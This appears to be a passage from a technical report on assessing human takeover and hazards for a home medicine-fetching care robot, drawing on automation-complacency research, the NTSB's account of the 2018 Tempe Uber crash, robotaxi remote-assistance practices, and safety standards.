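Only the operator can restart the care robot after a blockage or drive it into the bedroom, so the robot's mode table depends on her. But an entry such as "Fetching to teleoperation: operator, her own judgement" only gives her permission to act. It doesn't show that she will be at her desk, looking at the right screen and able to work out what has gone wrong in time. The maker could write the same entry for an untrained operator covering fifty homes.

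An assessor therefore has to compare two times: how long a real operator takes to notice the problem, understand it and act, and how long there is before somebody gets hurt or a dose is too late. The mode table includes some of the deadlines, such as the 30 minutes before a care worker brings the medicine, but not how long the operator takes to respond.

### Why standing by is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may "expand rather than eliminate" problems with the human operator, and that the more advanced a control system is, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator". Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which are often the hardest part. The operator's manual skills fade because she spends most of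 her shift watching, but she needs them more than ever when something unusual happens and she has to take over.

Suppose the care robot's operator used to drive every trip and now drives only the one in fifty that the robot can't handle. She gets less practice, and the trips she does drive are the hardest ones.

Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge drew on experiments on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events. They suggested that even a highly motivated person cannot pay proper attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

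Mica Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a related problem, the "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of what is going on and less likely to be able to take over when they have to.

As an invented example, suppose the care service's robot gets into trouble 100 times a year and the operator fails to rescue it 5 per cent of the time, leaving five failures. The maker improves the robot so that it gets into trouble only 20 times a year, but the operator now pays less attention and fails to rescue it 25 per cent of the time, so there are still five failures. If she failed only 10 per cent of the time, there would be two. A maker who tested the robot without the operator would report an 80 per cent improvement in both cases.

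The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined research on this problem after a fatal crash in Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes automation complacency as a drop in performance that occurs when people do not monitor an automated system closely enough. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB also cites the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Complacency is lower in simple tasks, but a care service operator monitoring ten homes on her screen does not have a simple task.

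Most of the evidence on mode changes in the previous section barely addresses this problem. Chiou and colleagues' operators took six or seven minutes to complete a route and had plenty to do, so their results can't show how someone would respond after two quiet hours.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Uber had added its own experimental driving system to the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat.

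Uber had defined the roles of the software and the operator in some detail. On a route mapped in advance, the software did all the driving, including turns, lane changes and traffic lights. The operator had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take control in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet, so her job sometimes required her to look away from the road.

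In emergencies, the software relied heavily on the operator. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, or for braking that built up faster than a set limit. The software then delayed braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm or the operator took over. It did not alert her when the delay began. If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the software braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually, but did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

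The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data and a camera that faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicts that the object will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
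| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the SUV's path; holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator has taken the wheel | Steers left |
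| 0 | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Steering |
| 0.7 after impact | Disengaged | Brakes |

The software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without predicting where she was going. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

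The data contain two measurements of how quickly Vasquez could take over. About 19 minutes before the crash, an audible alert warned her that the system would disengage, and she took manual control three seconds later. In the crash itself, she steered about one second and braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up. These times come from one person on one night, so they are a poor guide to how long other operators would take.

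The final alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be of much use. Even if it had sounded when the software first detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, a three-second takeover would not have finished in time. An alert when the software first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, would have left 2.6 seconds after such a takeover, more than the 2.1 seconds the NTSB calculated the SUV needed to stop. But nothing would have triggered an alert then, because the software had classified Herzberg as a vehicle outside the SUV's path.

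Only someone who was already watching the road could have corrected for that mistake. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was about 74 m ahead. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect her and start responding. The range is wide because drivers going round a curve do not usually look outside their own lane, so even a careful operator might have missed Herzberg at first. Vasquez spent about five of the last six seconds before impact looking down.

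While the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data show that she had not touched it around the time of the crash.

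The NTSB treats this as a typical effect of automation complacency. The show began streaming a few minutes before she reached a public road, which suggests that fatigue from watching an uneventful road was not the main cause. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which may have convinced her that the vehicle could drive it without her. A test that measured only how attention fades over a shift would have missed someone who wasn't watching from the start.

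Uber would have found no warning in Vasquez's record either. She had completed a three-week training programme, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award. If an assessor had asked only whether Uber had a trained human fallback, Uber could truthfully have answered yes.

### What the NTSB and the prosecutors decided

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It found that Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

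Uber had removed several safeguards that could have made up for an inattentive operator. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each vehicle, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more vehicles. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate how well the system would have worked, but independent track tests also showed that it could avoid such a crash or make it much less severe.

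Uber also had a camera pointing at every operator but rarely checked the video unless someone reported a problem. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The company therefore had evidence that its human fallback sometimes failed, but still made the system depend on one person.

After the crash, Uber went back to two people per vehicle and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's braking on and made its own software brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. The NTSB said only that the changes to oversight began to address the problem. Cameras can't detect whether an operator who is looking at the road understands what she sees.

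The company and the driver faced very different legal outcomes. In a letter of 4 March 2019, county attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, reports that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

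The NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture eight months after Polk's letter. Its investigations do not assign blame, and US law bars its accident reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. A criminal conviction of the operator is therefore consistent with a finding that the company contributed to the crash.

The law journal article calls Uber's vehicle Level 3, while the NTSB says the company was aiming for Level 4. An assessor could not have learned from either level that Uber required its operator to watch the road constantly, as the driver of a Level 2 car must.

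### People at a distance

Vasquez could reach the steering wheel, but many robotaxis now have nobody in the driver's seat, and the people who help them work in offices that may be in another country. In remote driving, a form of teleoperation, a person steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance. In remote assistance, a person gives permission or advice, such as which lane to use around a blocked road, and the vehicle's software still controls its motion.

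The care robot's mode table includes both remote driving and remote assistance. An operator who steers the robot into the bedroom is driving it remotely. If she looks at the camera picture and allows a stopped robot to resume fetching, she is giving remote assistance, because the robot then drives itself. The maker has to check different things for each. Remote driving needs a fast connection throughout, whereas remote assistance can work over a slower one if the robot checks its path again before moving, since a resident could step in front of it while the operator is deciding.

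Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, says its service relies on remote assistance. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), agents answer requests from the driving software but do not continuously monitor vehicles. The software may reject their advice. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent.

One exception, a tool for moving stopped vehicles, is harder to classify because a person who uses it does more than advise, even without using a remote steering wheel. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* describes the tool, which can prompt a stopped vehicle to move forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) in rare situations. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, only Waymo's Event Response Team,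 which is based in the United States and handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle.

Tesla gives its remote operators more authority. It told US senator Edward Markey that they can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph. Its answer appears in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office based on questions to seven companies. The report is openly critical of the industry, but it contains the fullest set of company answers.

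The companies were most forthcoming about delays on the connection between vehicle and operator:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case listed |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | None |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | None |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator; 80 ms back | None |
| Zoox | None listed | 333 ms |
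| Aurora | None | None |
| Tesla | None | None |

Tesla's missing figure matters most, because delay is more dangerous when a person is driving remotely. At 10 mph, a vehicle travels 1.3 m in 300 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In an earlier letter to the companies, the office described the finding more cautiously, as a reduction in "driving performance". For remote assistance, the report says that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay.

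These figures measure how long data takes to travel, not how long a person takes to respond. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) repeats Markey's statement that "response times" varied, but the report gives no human response times. Waymo compares its connection to the blink of an eye. A person who receives a request still has to look at the picture, understand the request and choose an answer, which will usually take far longer than 150 milliseconds.

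All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Without that rate, it is hard to tell from the number of staff whether somebody will be free. Waymo says it provides over 400,000 rides a week. With 70 agents on duty at all times, its staff work a total of 11,760 hours a week. If every ride led to one request, agents would have less than two minutes for each, even without breaks. If one ride in a hundred did, they would have almost three hours. According to Particle News, Waymo says its software resolves most requests before a person responds. This reduces the workload, but the rate is still unknown.

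The staff's qualifications vary too. About half of Waymo's agents work overseas and need a local driving licence, not an American one. Markey's office argues that this leaves them untested on American road rules. No other company in the inquiry has a similar policy, though Motional exempts a few people whose disabilities prevent them from getting a licence.

The companies also say that their software would ignore dangerous advice. As a counterexample, the report cites an NTSB investigation, which found that a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Although one incident does not show how often this happens, it shows that a person can cause an illegal manoeuvre without controlling the vehicle, so assessors need to test the advice as well as the driving.

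"Driverless" means that nobody is in the driver's seat. The label could apply to a vehicle that requests help once a month or at every junction, and to one that a person can drive remotely or only advise. Anyone comparing two driverless services would also need to know how many vehicles each person covers, how long a request waits for an answer, and what the vehicle does if nobody replies. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would typically pull over if they lost timely contact, which assumes that the vehicle can find a safe place to stop without help.

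American rules do not require companies to publish these details. In his February letter, Markey said that there was no minimum standard for connection delay and that only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States. At the end of March, his office announced that he had asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and was preparing legislation.

### A time budget for the care robot

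The care robot is much slower than a car, but its operator can still respond too late. Suppose the robot detects something in the hallway that it can't identify and requests help while continuing to move at 0.5 m/s. The operator needs 8 seconds to notice the request, look at the picture and respond. The connection takes 0.15 seconds each way, the same as Waymo's typical figure for its American centres.

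| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Request reaches the operator | 0.15 s | 0.08 m |
| Operator notices, looks and decides | 8 s | 4 m |
| Command reaches the robot | 0.15 s | 0.08 m |
| Total | 8.3 s | 4.15 m |

The medicine box is only 6 m away, so the robot would cover more than two-thirds of the trip before the operator could affect it. It therefore has to stop before asking her. Braking at 0.5 m/s², it can stop by itself in 25 cm. A faster connection would make little difference, because the operator takes 8 of the 8.3 seconds to respond.

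Connection delay matters more when the operator is already driving. Suppose the resident steps out of a doorway. The camera picture reaches the operator 0.2 seconds late, she takes one second to release the joystick, and her command takes 0.15 seconds to arrive. The robot travels 68 cm in that time and another 25 cm while it stops, for a total of 93 cm. The mode table's limit on camera delay accounts for only the first 10 cm. If the resident is less than a metre away, only automatic braking can prevent a collision. The maker should add it to the teleoperation mode, which would make that mode shared control.

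Stopping first removes the danger of driving into something while waiting, but the medicine is still on its way. The wait depends on how many other robots need the same operator. This is likely to be worst at breakfast, when many residents take their first dose. If *n* robots stop at once and she spends *h* seconds sorting out each one, the last robot waits:

*n* × 8.3 + (*n* − 1) × *h* seconds

| Robots stopped at once | Wait for the last robot if each job takes 1 minute | Wait if each job takes 4 minutes |
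|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 3 | 2 minutes 25 seconds | 8 minutes 25 seconds |
| 10 | 10 minutes 23 seconds | 37 minutes 23 seconds |

If each job took four minutes, the tenth resident would pass the 30-minute limit, and a care worker would have to bring her medicine. The care service could stagger the dose times where doctors allow it, or have a second operator on duty at breakfast. It needs to measure how long the jobs take before it can choose sensibly between these options.

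All these calculations assume the robot knows it needs help. In Tempe, the software did not detect the danger until it was too late for the operator to respond to an alert. Suppose the care robot mistakes the resident's foot for a shadow and keeps going. If the operator looks at each of her ten screens for five seconds in turn, she leaves each robot unwatched for 45 seconds at a time. A trip to fetch the medicine lasts 30 seconds, so she could miss all of it. The maker can name her as the person who helps a stopped robot, but not as the safeguard against dangers the robot fails to detect.

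### A test that the handover can fail

A useful takeover test comes without warning during an operator's ordinary shift, while she is supervising her usual number of homes over her usual connection. A maker's video of her taking over in eight seconds proves very little if she knew the request was coming. The maker and assessor should agree beforehand on what will count as failure. The test can use robots in a test flat while the robots she normally supervises keep working.

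| Staged event | The handover fails if |
|---|---|
| After two quiet hours, a suitcase blocks the hallway | The robot travels more than 25 cm after deciding to ask for help, or the operator takes more than 8 seconds to respond correctly |
| Three robots stop at breakfast time | The last one waits longer than 2 minutes 25 seconds |
| A dummy lies on the floor at the edge of the camera picture | The operator tells the robot to continue |
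| A robot heads for the wrong room without asking for help | The operator does not notice before it arrives, and the specification names her as the safeguard |

The dummy is there because a fast answer can still be wrong, as in the school bus incident. The robot that goes to the wrong room tests whether she is watching at all. She has ten screens to cover, so she will probably miss it, which would confirm the calculation above.

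A few successful trials are weak evidence that a person can take over reliably. If the true failure rate were 14 per cent, 20 trials in a row would still succeed about one time in 20. It takes about 60 trials without a failure to rule out a rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. The maker also has to spread the trials across operators and shifts, since 60 trials with the best operator would show only how well that operator takes over.

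The care service should repeat the test after any software update that makes the robot more reliable, because operators may start to pay less attention. If an operator then fails to notice the robot going to the wrong room, reminding her to concentrate is unlikely to be enough. The maker would need to program the robot to check which room it is in and stop if it is the wrong one, or give the operator fewer homes to monitor and test her again.

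## Assessing hazards and testing with the people affected

A robot may be too dangerous for a particular home even if its operator passes every takeover test. To judge this, an assessor has to work out what could harm the people there, how often that might happen and how bad it would be. The result is usually a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

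*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) summarises a Manchester workshop that asked six British regulatory and assurance bodies what evidence they expect for an autonomous robot. One answer was that the safety case must consider every mode of operation, including the fallback modes a robot enters after a failure. The workshop's examples were mostly inspection robots for railways, nuclear sites and piers, which do not work around frail people. But the requirement suits the care robot well, because its mode table already lists the modes, the defaults on failure and the permitted changes.

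### Listing the hazards

For each mode, the assessor first asks what could hurt somebody or keep the resident from getting the medicine. The table gives one example per mode, but a real list would be much longer.

| Mode | Hazard | Possible harm | What already limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding | The resident has taken out her hearing aids | Missed dose | The care service phones her after 10 minutes |
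| Fetching | The robot mistakes her foot for a shadow | Fall | Low speed |
| Teleoperation | She steps out less than 93 cm ahead of the robot | Collision | Automatic braking, if the maker has added it |
| Stopped | The robot stands in the hallway at night | Fall; late dose | A light and a spoken message; a care worker after 30 minutes |

The first row shows why the last column needs checking. A resident who can't hear the reminder probably won't hear the phone either, so the safeguard would fail for the same reason as the reminder. The maker might add a flashing lamp, or have the care service send someone if she doesn't answer.

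Changes of mode need their own list. System-theoretic process analysis, a method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, asks four questions about any command that controls a machine. Could harm follow if nobody gives the command, if somebody gives it when they shouldn't, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long? The last question suits steering better than a switch between modes, so for a switch the assessor can ask whether it might only half happen. Here are the answers for the change from stopped to fetching, which only the operator can start:

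- **It doesn't happen.** The operator never answers, and the medicine stays in the hallway.
- **It happens when it shouldn't.** She restarts the robot while the resident is standing beside it, outside the camera's view.
- **It happens at the wrong time.** She checks the picture, takes a phone call and restarts the robot two minutes later, when somebody has walked in front of it.
- **It half happens.** The wheels start before the obstacle detection does.

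Four modes allow 12 changes from one mode to another, and the care robot's table permits nine of them, so the assessor has 36 questions to answer. The other three changes need a test to confirm that the software blocks them. The assessor should also ask whether leaving a change out creates a hazard. For instance, the operator cannot go straight from reminding to teleoperation, so if the resident has fallen and doesn't answer the reminder, nobody can drive the robot over to look until it stops 10 minutes later.

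### What one level hides

An assessor who knew only that the robot was at "executive control" on Beer and colleagues' scale would have examined fetching and found the hazard of the foot. They would have missed the hearing aids and the 93 cm, which belong to modes that the label doesn't describe. Rating the robot by its most supervised mode instead would make the operator appear to be a safeguard against every hazard, although she is looking at other homes during most fetching trips.

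A single level also leaves out how many things the robot does. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, separate the level of autonomy from its scope, the range of functions the robot performs autonomously. In their example, a vacuum cleaner that crosses a room and avoids obstacles by itself has a narrower scope than one that also chooses when to clean so as not to disturb anybody. They add that designers sometimes have to trade level against scope, because a robot with more functions may need help with some of them.

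If an update allowed the care robot to fetch things from the bathroom, fetching would still be classed as executive control, but the robot could now skid on a wet floor or come in while the resident is undressed. An assessor who compared only the autonomy levels before and after the update would see no reason to reassess the hazards.

### One hazard in figures

Of the 36 questions, the easiest to put numbers on is what happens if the operator doesn't answer a stopped robot. Two doses a day make 730 trips a year. Suppose 5 per cent of trips need the operator, which makes 36.5 requests, and 4 per cent of requests go unanswered for the 30 minutes before the care service sends a worker. The expected number of failed handovers is then:

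730 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 1.46 a year

The next table shows the results of the same calculation when either the mode table or the way the resident uses the robot is different. It counts at most one request per trip.

| Version | Requests a year | Share unanswered | Failed handovers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As specified; she takes both doses in the living room | 36.5 | 4% | 1.5 |
| As specified; she takes the evening dose in bed | 383 | 4% | 15.3 |
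| Evening dose in bed; the robot may enter the bedroom by itself | 36.5 | 4% | 1.5 |
| Both doses in the living room; the robot first tries another route, which solves half of its problems | 18.3 | 4% | 0.7 |
| Both doses in the living room; a second operator gets any request the first one misses | 36.5 | 0.16% | 0.06 |

Fetching is at executive control in all five versions, yet the highest figure is more than 250 times the lowest. The tenfold jump in the second row comes from one entry in the mode table, which makes the robot stop at the bedroom door and wait for the operator to drive it in. Because the evening dose is taken in bed, the operator has to do this on every evening trip.

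The failure figure in the last row is too low. The calculation multiplies 4 per cent by 4 per cent, which assumes that the two operators miss requests for unrelated reasons. If a quarter of the unanswered requests came from a network failure that cut off both operators, about 1.1 per cent would still go unanswered, or 0.4 failed handovers a year. That is roughly seven times the figure in the table.

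When a handover fails, a care worker sets out with the medicine, so the resident misses a dose only if the worker arrives too late. If that happened one time in ten, the resident in the first row would miss a dose about once in seven years. A care service with 200 such homes would have 29 missed doses a year, so a risk that looks small to one family can be a regular event for the company. Whether either figure is acceptable depends on the medicine. A late vitamin tablet does no harm, but some drugs stop working within hours.

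The sum also leaves out dangers the robot fails to detect, and a maker could lower it by making the robot less likely to ask for help.

### Arguing from evidence

The assessor now has a list of hazards and some estimates of risk. The safety case connects them to evidence. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that it should state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, cover foreseeable misuse by operators, and include proof that operators can intervene when needed. Tests should combine simulation with physical trials, starting in restricted places. Part of the care robot's case might look like this:

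| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A fetching robot stops before it hits someone who steps in front of it | Braking tests on each kind of floor in the home | The robot detects the person |
| An operator restarts a stopped robot in time | Unannounced takeover tests; a count of unanswered requests | Each operator covers no more homes than in the tests |
| A dose that arrives 45 minutes late does no serious harm | A doctor's written opinion on this medicine | The prescription stays the same |

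If such a case fails after approval, the likely cause is an assumption that no longer holds. A new prescription could invalidate the third claim even if nobody changes the robot, so someone has to tell the care service when the prescription changes.

One home produces too few requests to measure a 4 per cent rate of unanswered requests. At that rate, more than one home in five would go a year without an unanswered request, and its owner might conclude that the service never fails. If 40 out of 1,000 requests went unanswered, the true rate would probably lie between 3 and 5.4 per cent, or between one and two failed handovers a year for each home. Collecting 1,000 requests would take 27 homes one year.

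Abeywickrama and colleagues also report that the case should show that the maker considered several designs, following the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This means reducing a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. For example, the care robot's maker would have to explain why it did not let the robot try another route. That change costs little and halves the failed handovers, but it also keeps the robot moving for longer near a resident who is unsteady on her feet. A maker who calculated only one of these hazards would miss the trade-off between them.

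The workshop report is the organisers' summary, with answers grouped by theme to keep the regulators anonymous. It is useful as a checklist, but a maker can't cite it as any one regulator's position.

### What the standards and EU law require

Fisher and colleagues reviewed standards in 2020 and found that most contained "little, if anything" about autonomy. The closest standard for the care robot is ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots like this one. The current edition, published in February 2014 (ISO, 2014), distinguishes autonomous, semi-autonomous and manual modes. Fetching fits the autonomous mode and teleoperation fits the manual mode, but the mode names don't specify who may switch between them.

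ISO registered the final draft of a second edition in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The new edition will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, but not medical applications. The maker of a robot that manages medicine should therefore find out early whether regulators will treat the robot as a medical device.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft circulated for comment, has separate headings for autonomous decisions and actions, restarting, people's awareness of the robot, and mental stress. Under autonomous decisions, it covers inherently safe design, safeguarding, information for users, and checks that the measures work. If a robot might mistake a foot for a shadow, safe design could mean making the robot too light and slow to knock anybody over, and safeguarding could mean adding a bumper that stops the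 wheels on contact. A warning in the manual ranks below both because it helps only if the resident reads and remembers it. The draft's wording could still change before publication.

ISO 10218 is newer but applies to industrial robots. Both parts were published in February 2025, replacing the 2011 editions, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*. The Robot Report adds that the new edition includes the formerly separate rules for collaborative robots, which work close to people. However, the scope of Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare robots, service robots and household products. Any requirements it sets for selecting modes therefore do not bind the care robot's maker, and an assessor should ask why a seller of home robots is advertising compliance with it.

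The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, sets rules for mode selection. If a machine's modes need different protective measures or ways of working, the manufacturer must fit a selector that people can lock in each position, or use another method that restricts certain functions to certain operators. The selected mode must override all the others except the emergency stop.

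A lockable switch makes sense on a factory machine but not on a robot that changes mode several times in one trip. The care robot's maker would probably choose the second option, letting only operators with a login start teleoperation. The rule on overriding fits the mode table well. The robot can't switch itself back to fetching while the operator drives, and anyone's stop command takes priority.

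The Regulation has further rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that are meant to work at varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. These rules might not apply to a care robot whose software stays the same between updates, but they are still a sensible test of its design. For example, an operator who loses her connection can't correct the robot, so the resident's stop command has to work without the network.

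Following the new ISO 13482 will not automatically prove compliance with the Regulation. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists the draft under both the Directive and the Regulation but does not mark it as harmonised. The EU must cite a standard in its Official Journal before manufacturers can rely on it to show that they meet the legal requirements it covers.

### Ethical hazards

Some harms involve neither physical injury nor delayed medicine. British Standard 8611 is a guide to finding and reducing ethical hazards in robots, which Reinmund and colleagues describe as threats to psychological, societal or environmental well-being. They cite the 2016 edition, which lists 20 such hazards, including deception and loss of privacy. BSI, the British standards body, issued a revised edition in 2023, so a new assessment should start from that. The method resembles ordinary hazard analysis,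 and the mode table also helps because the people at risk differ between modes.

Residents risk losing independence mainly when the robot reminds them or fetches things for them. A resident who has stopped keeping track of her own doses can't manage them on the day the robot breaks down, and one who gets too little help from the robot has to wait for a care worker. The maker can't set the right amount of help as a number in the specification.

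A robot can deceive a resident even if nobody lies to her. If it looks and sounds the same in fetching and teleoperation modes, she may believe she is alone with a machine while a stranger watches her through its camera. By the earlier calculation, this could happen 365 times a year in her bedroom if she takes her evening dose in bed. Letting the robot enter by itself would remove nearly all of those visits, but nobody would be watching when it drove past her walking frame in the dark. Her physical safety and her privacy conflict here, and an assessor who considers only one of them will recommend the wrong mode table for some residents.

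Operators face privacy hazards too. Eye trackers and wristbands like those in Zhao and others' system would give a care service a record of each operator's stress throughout the day, which a manager could use to decide whom to dismiss. The Tempe crash showed that there are good safety reasons to check that operators are paying attention, but the service could first try measuring how long requests wait for an answer. This would give it most of the information it needs without recording anyone's pulse.

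Reinmund and colleagues mention one case in which McGinn and others used BS 8611 to assess a disinfection robot at a hospital in Ireland. The case shows that a team can apply the standard to a working product. It is weaker evidence that the standard works for a robot that changes mode in somebody's home, without a hospital's staff and routines.

### Seven guidelines and the evidence behind them

Engineers can't find hazards like these by studying the robot alone. The first seven of Reinmund and colleagues' 11 guidelines describe how a team should do its research, and most of those seven involve other people.

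| Guideline | What it could mean for the care robot |
|---|---|
| 1: Select ethical robotics principles | Choose a published list at the start, and adapt it to the people in the home |
| 2: Determine the objectives of the robotic system | Aim for a resident who feels in charge of her medicine, as well as for doses on time |
| 3: Identify relevant stakeholders beyond users | Include the operator, the care workers, the doctor and the daughter who visits on Sundays |
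| 4: Conduct ethical risk assessment | Go through BS 8611 for each mode |
| 5: Sample representative participants from stakeholder populations | Recruit older people who take medicine every day, and working operators |
| 6: Create study design with stakeholder input | Ask residents whether they would accept tests in their bedrooms before planning any |
| 7: Develop holistic evaluation plan | Use established questionnaires, and interview people about what the numbers miss |

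Guidelines 5 to 7 address gaps that the review found in research on variable autonomy. The 42 papers it covered include 28 experiments in which people operated a robot. Half of these experiments took place in simulation, and most of the rest used indoor obstacle courses or similar artificial settings, although the usual reason for varying a robot's autonomy is that real places are complicated. Four papers reported field tests, at robotics competitions or on difficult terrain.

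The participants, like the places, were not typical. Eleven of the experiments relied on students from the researchers' own universities, five used members of the research team, and one recruited at the lead author's institution. For another 11, Reinmund and colleagues couldn't tell how the researchers had found their participants. (They give some of these counts out of 27 and others out of 28, but the four groups total 28.) A member of the team that built a robot knows what it is about to do, so the time she needs to take over is a poor guide to how long a care service operator would need on a Sunday night.

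Every experiment cast its participants as operators, and nobody studied the passenger, the bystander or the person in bed. The closest exception is a survey of older adults about how they would respond to a social robot whose autonomy changed, either automatically or when the user chose. The respondents were much like the care robot's resident, but they had to imagine the change rather than experience it.

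These gaps are good reasons to follow the guidelines, though they don't prove that the guidelines produce safer robots. As examples of the guidelines in use, Reinmund and colleagues point to McGinn's assessment and to a project on accidents with autonomous vehicles, in which Ten Holter and others drew on insurers, engineers, pedestrians and cycling groups to plan their research. Both projects followed some of the guidelines. According to the review, primary research has yet to investigate the link between variable autonomy and responsible robotics, so nobody has compared a robot whose makers followed all seven guidelines with one whose makers didn't.

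### What users say about control

*Preserving Sense of Agency*, from 2025, asked potential users how much control they wanted over a household robot. It compared four versions of the same robot: one was fully autonomous, one learned from the user's demonstrations and then worked by itself, one was controlled remotely by a professional operator, and one was steered entirely by the user. The 21 participants watched a short video of the robot and read a description of each version. They then rated how much in control they would feel by answering six questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

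| Version | Acts by itself | Third party programs or operates it | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| User steers it | No | No | 3.4 |
| User programs it | Yes | No | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | Yes, the manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Remote operator steers it | No | Yes, the operator | 1.4 |

The ratings come from a statistical model that the researchers fitted to the answers. In this model, a third party's involvement lowers the rating by 2.0 points and autonomous action by only 0.9. The two effects overlap, so a robot with both loses 1.9 points instead of 2.9. Participants who said they trusted the third party gave ratings 1.25 points higher, which would raise the remotely operated robot to 2.6. The researchers write that the user-programmed robot keeps its advantage even then, but its rating is 2.5, so it is at best tied with the remotely operated one.

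The bottom row matters most for the care robot. On nearly every scale of autonomy, teleoperation is the mode with the most human control. But the operator is a stranger in an office, so the resident may feel no more in charge than if the robot were acting alone. A maker who lowered the robot's autonomy level to give control back to the resident could easily give it to the operator instead.

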